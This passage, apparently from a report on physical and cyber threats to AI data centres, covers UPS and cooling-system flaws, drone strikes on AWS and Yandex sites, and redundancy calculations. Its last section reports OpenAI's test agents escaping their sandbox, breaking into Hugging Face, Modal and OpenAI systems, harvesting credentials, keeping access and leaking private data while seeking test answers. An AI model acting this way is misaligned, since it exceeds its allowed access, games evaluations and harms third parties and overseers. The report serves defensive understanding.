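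A single short stop seems unlikely to have long-term consequences for training a model, although Bloomberg Government reported that even the slightest disruption can. With a checkpoint every 25 minutes and a restart that takes 15, as in the earlier example, the cluster would lose less than half an hour on average. But if an intruder forced a restart every 30 minutes, the cluster would spend 15 minutes restarting and 15 minutes training, so it would never reach its next checkpoint. The run would make no progress, even though every chip still worked. Staff could save checkpoints more often, but they would first have to realise that the stops were not ordinary faults.

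### Three disclosures

The table compares three sets of flaws that security companies disclosed between 2022 and 2025.

| Equipment | What an attacker could do | Number of devices | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC Smart-UPS (2022) | Take over the UPS and install false firmware | APC had sold over 20 million UPS devices | Available about four months after the maker learned of the flaws |
| CyberPower's power-management software and Dataprobe's iBoot PDU (2023) | Cut the power to connected equipment | Over 750 iBoot units reachable from the internet in 2021 | Available on the day of disclosure |
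| AMI MegaRAC management controllers (2025) | Control a server without a password | Over 1,000 reachable from the internet | AMI's fix came out on 11 March 2025; server makers then had to pass it on |

Armis' *TLStorm* describes three flaws that the security company found in APC's uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). Armis reported them to APC's owner, Schneider Electric, on 31 October 2021 and made them public in March 2022. Two were in the connection between newer models and the manufacturer's cloud service, and let an attacker impersonate that service. The third, which affected almost every model, was that APC encrypted its firmware but did not sign it, so a UPS could not verify that an update was genuine.

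In its laboratory, Armis used the flaws to destroy a UPS over a network, and the device went up in smoke. IT Security Guru (2022) reported that neither company knew of anyone using the flaws in a real attack.

In August 2023 the security company Trellix disclosed four flaws in CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise, which staff use to manage a data centre's equipment from one place, and five in Dataprobe's iBoot power distribution unit. Trellix's *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* explains that an attacker could combine the flaws to get past the sign-in and take full control. Trellix had found no malicious use of them. A count of 750 iBoot units left out those that customers managed through a cloud service, so the real number was probably much higher.

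The MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was harder to fix because AMI supplies its software to many server makers, and each had to build AMI's correction into its own update before customers could install it. HPE and Lenovo had done so by the time The Hacker News (2025) covered the flaw. Customers also had to take each server out of service to install the update, which gives the operator of a busy AI cluster a financial reason to postpone it. SecurityWeek, which reported the count of exposed controllers, said the number at risk could be significantly higher. An intruder already inside a network can reach controllers that are not exposed to the internet.

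### Attacks outside the laboratory

Of the three disclosures, only the MegaRAC flaw has led to confirmed attacks. CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use on 25 June 2025, fifteen weeks after AMI's fix, and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to address it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list. The public record does not identify the victims or describe what the attackers did, so the listing is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw to shut down a data centre.

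According to Armis, intruders in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid remotely hacked uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which provide backup power, along with many other kinds of equipment.

Reports from 2026 of hackers targeting data centre power equipment vary in quality. The headline of TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption* (2026) says that hackers are targeting this equipment, but the article describes research by Claroty, a company that sells protection for industrial equipment. Claroty found flaws in network cards for Vertiv's UPS devices and in Trane's cooling controllers. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* makes clear that these were demonstrations. Claroty worked with both makers to fix the flaws before publishing them.

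Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, made a larger claim in April. It said it had gained access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks after attacking a French data centre and Alpha Technologies, which supplies backup power. Claroty's *State of CPS Security* relays the claim and the group's screenshots from Vecert, a threat intelligence company. There appears to be no independent confirmation. A screenshot of a monitoring page may show that the group could see the devices, but not that it could switch them off.

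Symantec's *Behind the Power Outage* (2026) describes a better-documented intrusion with a different purpose. The intruder misused PowerPanel Business, a CyberPower program that shuts down smaller companies' computers cleanly when the power fails. The program needs permission to run commands on important machines, and the intruder used it to run commands on the server that held an organisation's accounts and passwords, collected credentials and left a program behind to keep access. Symantec does not say that the victim was a data centre and describes no interference with the power.

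This case matters for model weights as well as uptime. If an AI developer installs UPS software on the server that manages its administrators' accounts, an attacker could use a flaw in that software to reach the checkpoint store. The people who maintain the batteries may not know that their software could expose the weights to theft.

### The attack on refrigeration

The clearest evidence that attackers will tamper with cooling comes from supermarkets. In the early hours of 12 October 2026, intruders took control of refrigeration systems at roughly 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and up to 100 Coopérative U shops across France (Martin (2026), *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a day (Leicester and Corder (2026), *French cybersecurity authority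 warns attack may be ongoing*).

The intruders triggered the defrost function, which normally warms a unit briefly to melt the ice. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, so it would not flag a legitimate command given at the wrong time. The equipment ran older software from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. *Dangerous flaws in refrigeration equipment were disclosed months before retail attacks* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claroty had warned in August of serious flaws in the web interface of one Danfoss controller. It is unclear whether the attackers used those flaws.

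Further attacks hit shops in eleven other European countries, and intruders raised the temperature at three French blood plasma storage sites. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) had already reported an attack in which intruders with a good understanding of the machinery and its safety weaknesses released refrigerant into the atmosphere. Pro-Russian hackers claimed responsibility for the European campaign (Okunytė, 2026), but investigators had not publicly established who was behind it by early November.

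Many owners reacted quickly. Between 9 October and 5 November, the number of Danfoss systems of one type visible on the internet fell from 3,004 to 708, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (2026). The number for a comparable Copeland product fell only from 3,708 to 2,420. The Danfoss owners could probably act this fast because taking a controller off the internet is much quicker than replacing it.

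Data centres are harder to reach than these shops were. In Claroty's July 2026 survey of large data centres, only one of 3,695 cooling systems was directly exposed to the internet. But 1,204, about a third, communicated with another system that had a risky connection to the internet. An attacker who broke into that system could then try to break into the cooling. The supermarket attacks show that some people have the skill and motive to attempt this.

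### What operators can change

*When Cyber Meets Concrete*, by the consulting firm BRG, describes such an attack on a data centre in what it calls a "case study-style scenario". An intruder steals an outside cooling technician's password, signs in to the building management system, hides the alarms and gradually reduces the cooling. The servers shut down within forty minutes and customers lose service for about three hours. BRG names no operator, place or date, so the scenario should not count as a real incident, but the weaknesses in it are common and the remedies at the end are sensible.

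The most important measure is a separate network for facility systems. Much of this equipment uses decades-old communication protocols that cannot check who sent a command. Claroty found such insecure protocols on 88 per cent of building management systems. Patching does not fix this, because the equipment is working as designed, so the operator has to stop strangers from reaching it.

In Claroty's survey of 174,577 power, cooling and other infrastructure devices, 18 per cent were one hop away from the internet. The share was highest for power distribution units (PDUs), at 41 per cent. Claroty reports that 0.4 per cent of devices were directly exposed, but its count of 993 devices is closer to 0.6 per cent. Claroty sells products that find these exposures, but its data come from equipment in use, which makes them more informative than a laboratory demonstration.

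An operator has to find the equipment before separating it. CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* recommends immediately listing every UPS and making sure none can be reached from the internet. It notes that the IT department, building staff, maintenance workers or an outside contractor may be responsible for a UPS, so each may assume that another is looking after it.

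Network separation can fail. Operators often run several networks through the same switches and rely on settings to keep them apart. Two months after the UPS flaws became public, Armis disclosed flaws in Aruba and Avaya switches that could let an attacker cross from one network to another. Separate physical switches are therefore worth the cost for the pumps, power and management controllers of a large AI cluster. If a dashboard elsewhere needs temperature readings, the operator can send them through a device that lets data out but nothing back in.

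Outside technicians still need access, but it can be time-limited. A technician's account opens for an agreed job and closes when the job ends, so a stolen password stops working then. Each technician needs a personal account with a second proof of identity. The company in BRG's scenario had several people sharing one account. Time-limited access can delay an emergency repair, so someone who can approve a visit or a connection needs to be on duty at all hours.

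Independent temperature sensors expose false readings because they send their measurements to staff by a route that the building management system does not control. If the main screen shows 25°C and the separate sensors show 40°C, staff know that something is wrong. The sensors would stop an intruder from hiding an attack, but they would not prevent the attack itself.

Firmware checks address the third APC flaw. The manufacturer signs each update, and the device rejects any update without a valid signature. Operators should also compare a management controller's firmware with a trusted copy whenever the server changes hands. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious firmware left by one customer in a rented server could still be there for the next. AI developers that rent whole machines from a cloud company face the same risk.

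These checks do little to protect equipment that nobody updates. Claroty found outdated firmware on 40 per cent of building management systems and 59 per cent of power-monitoring devices. Updating a UPS requires planned downtime and carries some risk. A backup unit of the same model usually has the same flaw, so an attacker can disable both.

As a last resort, staff can run the cooling by hand, but they need valves and switches that work when the control network is down, and practice using them. Without that option, disconnecting a suspect system can cause much of the disruption the attacker intended. In the Netherlands, a supermarket chain owned by Ahold Delhaize halted home deliveries when it shut down systems as a precaution during the October attacks.

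### How long a liquid-cooled cluster can wait

Tenable's *Securing data centers in the agentic AI era* warns that loss of cooling may force an AI cluster to shut down to save the hardware. How long staff have to step in first depends on how quickly the machines heat up. That time is roughly the mass that absorbs the heat, multiplied by its specific heat (the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree) and the permitted temperature rise, then divided by the power. The table assumes a 20°C rise and uses round numbers for illustration. Claroty puts the heat from a hot rack at more than 100,000 British thermal units an hour, or about 29 kilowatts.

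| Situation | What absorbs the heat | Time to warm by 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air-cooled rack, 10 kilowatts | A tonne of metal | About 17 minutes |
| Hot rack, 29 kilowatts | A tonne of metal | About 6 minutes |
| Liquid-cooled hall, chillers off but pumps running | 1,000 litres of water per megawatt | About 84 seconds |
| The same hall with a storage tank | 10,000 litres of water per megawatt | About 14 minutes |
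| Liquid-cooled chip of 1,000 watts, pumps off | Half a kilogram of copper and a little water | About 8 seconds |

Liquid-cooled chips heat up quickly once the flow stops because they produce so much heat in a small space, which is also why operators cool them with liquid instead of air. The liquid itself does not cause the short times, since water absorbs heat very well. Real halls will differ from these estimates, but a technician cannot reach a valve in eight seconds.

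Manual fallback therefore works only if something else gives staff time to act. A tank of cold water can temporarily cover for a failed chiller, and pumps on their own protected power supply can keep that water moving. Automatic protection has to handle the failures these measures don't cover. In the earlier example, a checkpoint took 30 seconds to save, so a cluster that lost its chillers could save its work and shut down cleanly, but one that lost its pumps would have to return to its last checkpoint.

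Automatic shutdown creates a weakness, because an intruder who can fake a temperature alarm can stop the cluster. The shutdown controls should therefore read several independent, directly wired sensors and act only when most of them show overheating.

### Cheap sabotage and slow repairs

The outages described so far would mostly last hours or days. But the American consultancy Gladstone AI claimed in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, partly because many critical components come mainly from China and have long waiting lists. Gladstone withheld the method, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from checking the estimate.

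The low cost is believable. The attack on French refrigeration probably cost the attackers far less than the tens of millions of euros that one chain lost in a day. A single flaw can also affect every device of the same model, so attacking a hundred devices may cost less than a hundred times as much as attacking one.

The evidence for an outage that long is weaker. French shops were restocking within two days. Even after the Daejeon fire, most of the systems were running again in seven weeks. None of the network attacks described above destroyed a data centre's power or cooling plant. However, these cases do not refute Gladstone's claim, because none involved the loss of a large transformer or another part that takes months to replace. Public research on the wider effects has been slow. CISA had wanted to study how data centre failures could spread to other services, but Bloomberg Government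 reported in April 2026 that the work had stopped during a partial government shutdown.

An operator can prepare without settling the argument. It can list every part whose loss would stop the site, ask suppliers how long a replacement would take, and find out whether a remote command could destroy the part or only switch it off. Protective relays that trip without instructions from a computer can turn many destructive faults into short outages. The operator can buy a spare for a part that could still fail and would take six months to replace. If a $2 billion site has a useful life of five years, leaving it idle for half a year wastes about $200 million, enough to buy many spare pumps and transformers.

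## Amazon in the Gulf: data centres hit by drones

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. The sites belonged to the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Spare parts were little use to Amazon while a building was on fire and might soon be attacked again. Six months later, Amazon told customers that it could not restore some of the data stored at the sites.

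### The strikes and what they damaged

On 28 February the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 pm local time the next day, a fire broke out at an AWS data centre in the UAE. Amazon said in its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, that unidentified "objects" had struck the building. According to The Stack, the company did not name drones as the cause until about 36 hours after it first reported the disruption. By then drones had hit a second UAE site directly, and another had struck close to a site in Bahrain. These appear to be the first physical attacks on a data centre belonging to one of the largest cloud companies. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data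 Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, in a post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Servers that have only lost power usually start again when it returns, but broken or soaked ones may not. At the first site, the fire department switched off both the main supply and the generators while it worked, so the generators could not provide backup power. Amazon has not published how much each kind of damage contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether a different way of fighting the fires would have saved any data.

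Amazon's UAE region has three availability zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail independently. The strikes badly impaired two of them. The third kept running, though some of its services that depended on the other two had trouble. By 3 March at least 25 AWS services were down and 34 were degraded across the two countries. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a regional IT disruption for the loss of its mobile app, without naming Amazon. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) confirms the disruption with outside measurements, which show that connections to both regions failed unusually often for several days.

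### From disruption to permanent loss

On 23 March drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again, and the company told The National (2026) that it was helping customers move elsewhere. On 1 April an Iranian strike started a fire at an Amazon site in Bahrain, a day after the Revolutionary Guards had threatened American companies, according to Pattanaik (2026) in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. An internal memo described one zone in Bahrain and one in the UAE as "hard down", Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*. Later in April Bahrain lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. In July Iran said it had fired missiles at two of Amazon's Bahrain data centres, and satellite images showed damage to both, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data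 centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

Amazon admitted on 30 April that its UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications. Traffic to the region stayed low through the second quarter (Ohlsen, *Natural disasters and government interference*). Repairs were slow because cooling systems had failed, a chip shortage made replacement parts hard to get, and Amazon risked losing new equipment if the fighting resumed (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

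On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in one UAE zone, mec1-az2, or anything stored only in the Bahrain region, regardless of zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes both announcements. The early March drone strikes may not have caused all of the loss in Bahrain, because three more attacks disrupted or damaged sites there before Amazon announced it.

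### What availability zones assume

AWS divides its data centres into 39 regions, three of them in the Middle East. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other, according to Fortune (2026).

The zones are this close because distance delays the copying of data between them. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between zones 100 kilometres apart takes about a millisecond. A bank can therefore wait for two zones to record a payment before confirming it to the customer, which keeps both copies up to date. If the second copy were 5,000 kilometres away, each confirmation would take at least 50 milliseconds. Companies usually let such distant copies lag slightly, so they may lose the last few seconds of data in a disaster.

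Separate zones protect customers from failures that strike one place at a time, such as a power cut, a flood, a broken chiller or a battery fire like the one in Daejeon. This protection depends on the zones failing independently. In the earlier example, three copies that each had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year had a one in a million chance of all being lost.

In a war, several sites can fail at once. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary risk, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that gives each site in the region a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed. The annual chance of losing all three sites to war is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. Moving one copy to another continent restores much of the protection.

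| Where the three copies are | Yearly chance of losing all three, ordinary risks only | With the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Three zones in one region | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Two zones in the region, one on another continent | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the size of the effect doesn't depend much on them, because even a small chance of a shared disaster outweighs the tiny chance of three separate accidents.

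Spare computing capacity also limits how many zone failures a region can survive. If work is spread evenly over three zones, each must keep a third of its capacity free so that the other two can take over when one fails. To survive the loss of two zones, each would need to keep two-thirds free, and customers would have to pay for three times the computers they normally use, which few would do in peacetime. After the strikes, Amazon told its own teams to use as little capacity as possible in the two regions, so that customers had room to work while they moved out.

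Amazon said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)). A customer there could have followed the usual advice to spread its data over several zones and still lost all of it.

### Which customers kept their data

| Where the data was | What happened to it |
|---|---|
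| Only in the UAE zone mec1-az2 | Lost |
| Only in one of the other two UAE zones | Amazon was still working on those zones in September |
| Only in Bahrain, in one zone or several | Lost |
| Copied to another region before access failed | The copy survived |

According to Amazon, most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by September. Some restored backups, and others copied data they could still reach. Amazon has not said how many customers did neither or how much data they lost.

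Customers who copied their data after the first strikes relied partly on luck. Amazon advised them in early March to move or replicate it, and Bahrain did not go completely offline until April, so many had several weeks to act. Customers with data only in the hardest-hit UAE zone may have had no time at all. A backup already in another region did not depend on which building the drones hit. A backup in another city would have saved most of the data in Indonesia and South Korea, but in the Gulf that might not have been far enough away, so the copy needed to be in another country.

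Some organisations can't freely store their data abroad. UAE law, for example, generally requires health records to stay in the country. A hospital could obey that law by keeping copies of its records in all three UAE zones, but the same war threatened all three. Governments that want data stored locally could still allow an encrypted emergency copy abroad, with the key held at home and in an embassy.

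### Yandex and Kyiv

Attacks in Russia and Ukraine that autumn showed that spacing sites further apart is not always enough. Ukrainian drones hit three of the six Russian data centres run by Yandex, the country's largest internet company. They struck Sasovo on the night of 7 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on the night of 10 October. Two of the sites shut down completely (Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

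These towns are roughly 200 kilometres or more apart, at least twice the maximum distance between AWS zones in a region. That distance would protect against almost any flood or power cut, but an attacker can deliberately target every site. The copies need to be out of the same attacker's reach, or in places it has no wish to attack.

The Vladimir strike alone disabled an entire availability zone and more than 80 cloud services, and about 5,000 residents lost power when two substations shut down, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. People across Russia had trouble booking taxis, ordering food and making payments. Yandex then advised its cloud customers to consider recovery plans that did not rely solely on switching between parts of its own infrastructure. Russian state media reported that Yandex had agreed with three competitors to help customers move. Yandex also changed its terms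 of service so that it is not liable when drone strikes keep it from meeting its obligations, which leaves more of the cost with customers.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. At least six of those were damaged in late September. An attack on 23 September disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. One provider, KyivLink, restored service the same day by using other routes, which is easier for a network than for a data centre. Russia claimed that two of the Kyiv sites had handled communications for Ukraine's armed forces and intelligence services. No independent source has confirmed this, and both companies advertise ordinary commercial services, as 三村 (2026) notes in *ロシア軍の攻撃でウクライナ キーウのデータセンター・通信設備が損傷 約10万世帯でインターネット障害*.

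Two days after the attack, the Ukrainian government decided to strengthen protection of its data centres. Russia's digital development minister said in October that his ministry was talking to the defence ministry about protecting Yandex's sites.

### What an operator may do about a drone

Aviation law severely limits how data centre owners may respond to drones, according to Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026). In the United States a drone counts as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down may be committing a federal crime. US law also bans private companies from using radio jammers. These rules protect the public, since a bullet or a falling drone can hurt people nearby, and jamming can interfere with aeroplanes and emergency calls.

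The rules matter most for small drones flown from a nearby car park to photograph a site or drop something on it. Guards can look for the pilot and call the police. Even if the law allowed guards to shoot, they could do nothing about a military drone launched from hundreds of kilometres away, because it carries a large explosive charge and stopping it takes an air defence system.

Detection is still useful in both cases. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 200 seconds to cover the last ten kilometres. That gives staff time to reach a shelter, and a cluster could save a checkpoint if it needs only 30 seconds to do so. But the checkpoint would probably be in the same building. The 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example took over three hours to send to another site, but a connection a hundred times faster would send it in just under two minutes. In a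 war zone, a very fast link may therefore protect a training run better than a thicker roof.

Interest in physical protection has grown, though it is hard to measure. Members of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, have raised concerns about drones, though operators have publicly reported very few incidents. Jane Mason, who runs Integrated Security Systems, told Bloomberg that people see a greater physical risk now that data centres count as critical infrastructure. Her company sells blast-proof panels, so it benefits when customers share that view. Neither source gives figures for how many guards operators have hired or drone detectors they have bought.

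### Walls, bunkers and interceptors

Integrated Security Systems estimates that perimeter walls, server protection and similar features add about 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre. These features can stop fragments from a drone that explodes nearby, as one did in Bahrain, more easily than they can stop a direct hit.

Putting the whole site underground costs about twice as much as building above ground, according to a bunker builder cited in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. A concrete shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million before the power, cooling and servers. That is a small fraction of the $30 billion planned for the first gigawatt of the UAE's AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but a gigawatt would need many such shelters.

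Rock also protects only the equipment beneath it. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so an underground gigawatt cluster would still need large cooling equipment in the open air, as well as power lines, substations and network cables that surface somewhere. Drones could stop the cluster by destroying this exposed equipment, but the chips and stored data would probably survive. Underground sites would therefore have done more to protect the data of Amazon's customers than to keep services running.

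Air defence can protect the surface equipment too. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the Gulf states stopped most of what Iran fired at them. Of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones Iran had launched by 6 May, 150 missiles and 253 drones hit something. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

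Even with a high average interception rate, a single site can be at serious risk. If the defences stop 95 per cent of drones and Iran sends twenty at one data centre, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent. Stopping 99 per cent would cut that chance to 18 per cent. Soliman accepts that the advantage could shift back and forth as both sides improve their weapons. He says a government can put interceptors around each cluster or rely on the national system that also protects cities and hospitals. He thinks the national system could cost more and be riskier if its coverage is thin. Local interceptors suit a few very large campuses better than dozens of small sites, since each site needs its own.

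The UAE began reviewing its plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the design of the campus. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site of 26 square kilometres (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). Officials were considering underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, said work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

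Most of these measures were still only plans in the autumn of 2026.

| Measure | State in September and October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moving AWS customers to other regions | Mostly done |
| Replacing AWS's damaged equipment in the UAE | Under way, with no completion date |
| Extra protection for workers building the Abu Dhabi campus | Introduced at the peak of the war |
| Changes to shield the first phase of the campus | Expected |
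| Spreading the rest of the campus across the UAE | Likely, but no final plan announced |
| Underground and mountain sites | Under consideration |
| Interceptors, jammers and blast-resistant concrete | Being considered for the new design; none reported as built |
| Stronger protection in Ukraine | Government decision of 25 September |
| Protection for Yandex's sites | Under discussion |

In its announcements, Amazon mentions moving customers, suspending some of their bills and replacing damaged infrastructure. It has not promised a bunker or an air defence system. Some accounts claim that Amazon has already fortified its Gulf sites, but they give no source. Amazon said it would give another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

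### Why a training run can't move as easily

A company that already has its data in another region can move a web service there within hours. The service needs only a small fraction of that region's servers, and some are usually free because the cloud company's many customers need them at different times. A large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of chips at once, linked by fast networks and available for weeks.

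Suppose a strike destroys a one-gigawatt cluster when a training run has 60 days to go. The developer has a recent checkpoint abroad and can rent a 200-megawatt cluster with the same kind of chip. The remaining work would take about 300 days there, by which time competitors might have released better models. To finish on time, the developer would need another gigawatt cluster that was idle or doing work it could postpone. The chief executive of an Amazon partner told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. A war that damaged several sites would make it scarcer.

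Drones hit Yandex's data centres in Sasovo and Vladimir within four days of each other. Sasovo reportedly houses two of the company's three AI supercomputers, and Vladimir houses the third. Yandex has not disclosed whether the supercomputers were damaged. If they were, it can restart its web services on ordinary servers at its other sites, but it may have nowhere of its own to train a large model.

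The UAE now seems to prefer dispersal, which makes a training run that spans several sites easier to interrupt. If a run needs five one-gigawatt sites, a hit on any one of them stops it. If each site independently has a 10 per cent chance of being hit during the run, the chance that at least one is hit is 41 per cent. The developer can reduce the harm with software that drops a lost site and continues on the other four, though the remaining work would then take about a quarter longer. The developer also needs very fast links between the sites, and those are targets too. Without such software, dispersal does more to protect the country's investment than to protect a particular run.

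Running a finished model is much easier to spread across sites than training one. A developer can keep copies of the weights in several countries and send requests to any working site with spare chips. But each extra copy is another that could be stolen, and a strike makes theft easier because staff leave, electric locks may lose power, and firefighters and salvage crews enter a building that few people could enter before. If the drives were encrypted and the keys kept in another country, anyone who took the drives from the wreckage would be unable to read them.

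### Arguments over building in the Gulf

Soliman makes the fullest case for continuing to build large clusters in the region. He argues that Gulf governments will pay the $30 billion to $50 billion that a gigawatt of computing costs, and can wait decades for a return. He adds that energy there is cheap and abundant, and that a request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel to the Gulf and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds for the US east coast. Mayank Maheshwari, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said that before the war the region had been a prime candidate for data centres because of its power, capital, helpful regulation and close ties with Washington (Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*). The head of AWS was still optimistic about the region after the strikes (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's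 *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*).

The argument about location applies mainly to answering users' requests, since distance from users doesn't affect a training run. Even for those requests, a delay of 150 milliseconds matters less when a model takes several seconds to write its answer, though it would be noticeable in a spoken conversation. The advantage also depends on undersea cables. Iran was closing the Strait of Hormuz while the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were threatening the Red Sea, so both cable routes were in conflict zones at once. Doug Madory of the network analysis company Kentik said that closing both would be "a globally disruptive event" (Fortune (2026)).

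The argument about energy has a similar weakness, which Soliman recognises. Cheap power is an advantage only while the power stations work, and he warns that attacks on them would bring a different order of risk. AI clusters depend on data centres, the energy systems that supply them and undersea cables. Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued during the first week of the war that adversaries could target all three (Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*).

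Soliman argues that threatened industries can thrive. His examples include Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion, and Ukraine, whose defence industry has grown under bombardment. Nobody has bombed Taiwan's chip factories, however, whereas Iran has repeatedly hit data centres in the Gulf. Ukraine is a closer comparison, but it had little choice about where to build, while an American AI company can train its models in Texas.

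Winston Ma, a professor at New York University who invests in AI, doubts that the money is enough. He told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for the buildings and the power, but that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Soliman replies, in effect, that Gulf governments provide much of the capital and so take much of the risk away from those companies. That covers the loss of the building, but a developer would still lose months if a strike stopped its most important training run.

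In April Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening the largest project, the Abu Dhabi campus, with a map showing its location, which was not then public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. The UAE can't move the campus, which is already under construction. Armed forces now use AI for logistics, intelligence and choosing targets, so an enemy can argue that a large cluster is a military target, as Iran did about Amazon's data centres and Russia did about the sites in Kyiv.

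These arguments suggest that a developer can reasonably serve finished models from several modest Gulf sites, because data centres in other countries can take over if one fails. The region is a poor fit for a training run that would fill the only suitable cluster, until the war ends or the developer has somewhere else to continue the run. Investors seem to be hedging in a similar way. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that in March they expected businesses to spread their data over more places, Europe to benefit, and the UAE to look abroad for some of its sites.

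The Gulf governments have not slowed their data centre plans. In early September Khazna, the company building the Abu Dhabi campus, said it would deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026 and had seen no fall in demand. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion towards more than six gigawatts of capacity. Brookfield, an investment company, had confirmed its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar.

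American technology companies were more cautious. Amazon announced up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028, which is small for an AI site, and Microsoft confirmed that a Saudi region would open to customers in November. OpenAI was expected to take one of the five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi and said it was making good progress there. But it had not signed a lease by mid-September, more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

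## Hugging Face: an AI platform breached by AI models

People chose the targets in the attacks described so far. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the repository for AI models and datasets, without being told to. They also broke into a customer's application at the cloud company Modal Labs and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

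OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked as agents, each carrying out a long series of steps by itself, and OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it puts on its public models. The agents left their test environment, which should have had no internet access, and began looking for answers elsewhere.

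The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Most already had the correct answers but wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found them. The intrusion did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

### What the agents reached

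The agents got into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July through flaws in how its servers processed uploaded datasets. By the next day they had spread to several clusters and collected credentials for databases, code and cloud services. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

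Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders altered any public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. Tampering was the most important question for users because many organisations run downloaded models on their own systems, and an altered copy of a popular one could have spread the intrusion to them. The agents had also found 14 users' access tokens exposed on the internet, all with permission to make changes.

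Agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same platform. The data presumably belonged to whoever had uploaded it, so the copying probably exposed at least one user's private data. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was still checking whether other customers' or partners' data was affected.

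The Modal breach came first. On 9 July an agent found an application that a Modal customer was using to run a similar hacking test. The agent took control of the isolated space where the application ran code, found no useful answers there, and kept its access as a base for later attacks. A customer's software can be used in an attack even if the operator has secured its own layers.

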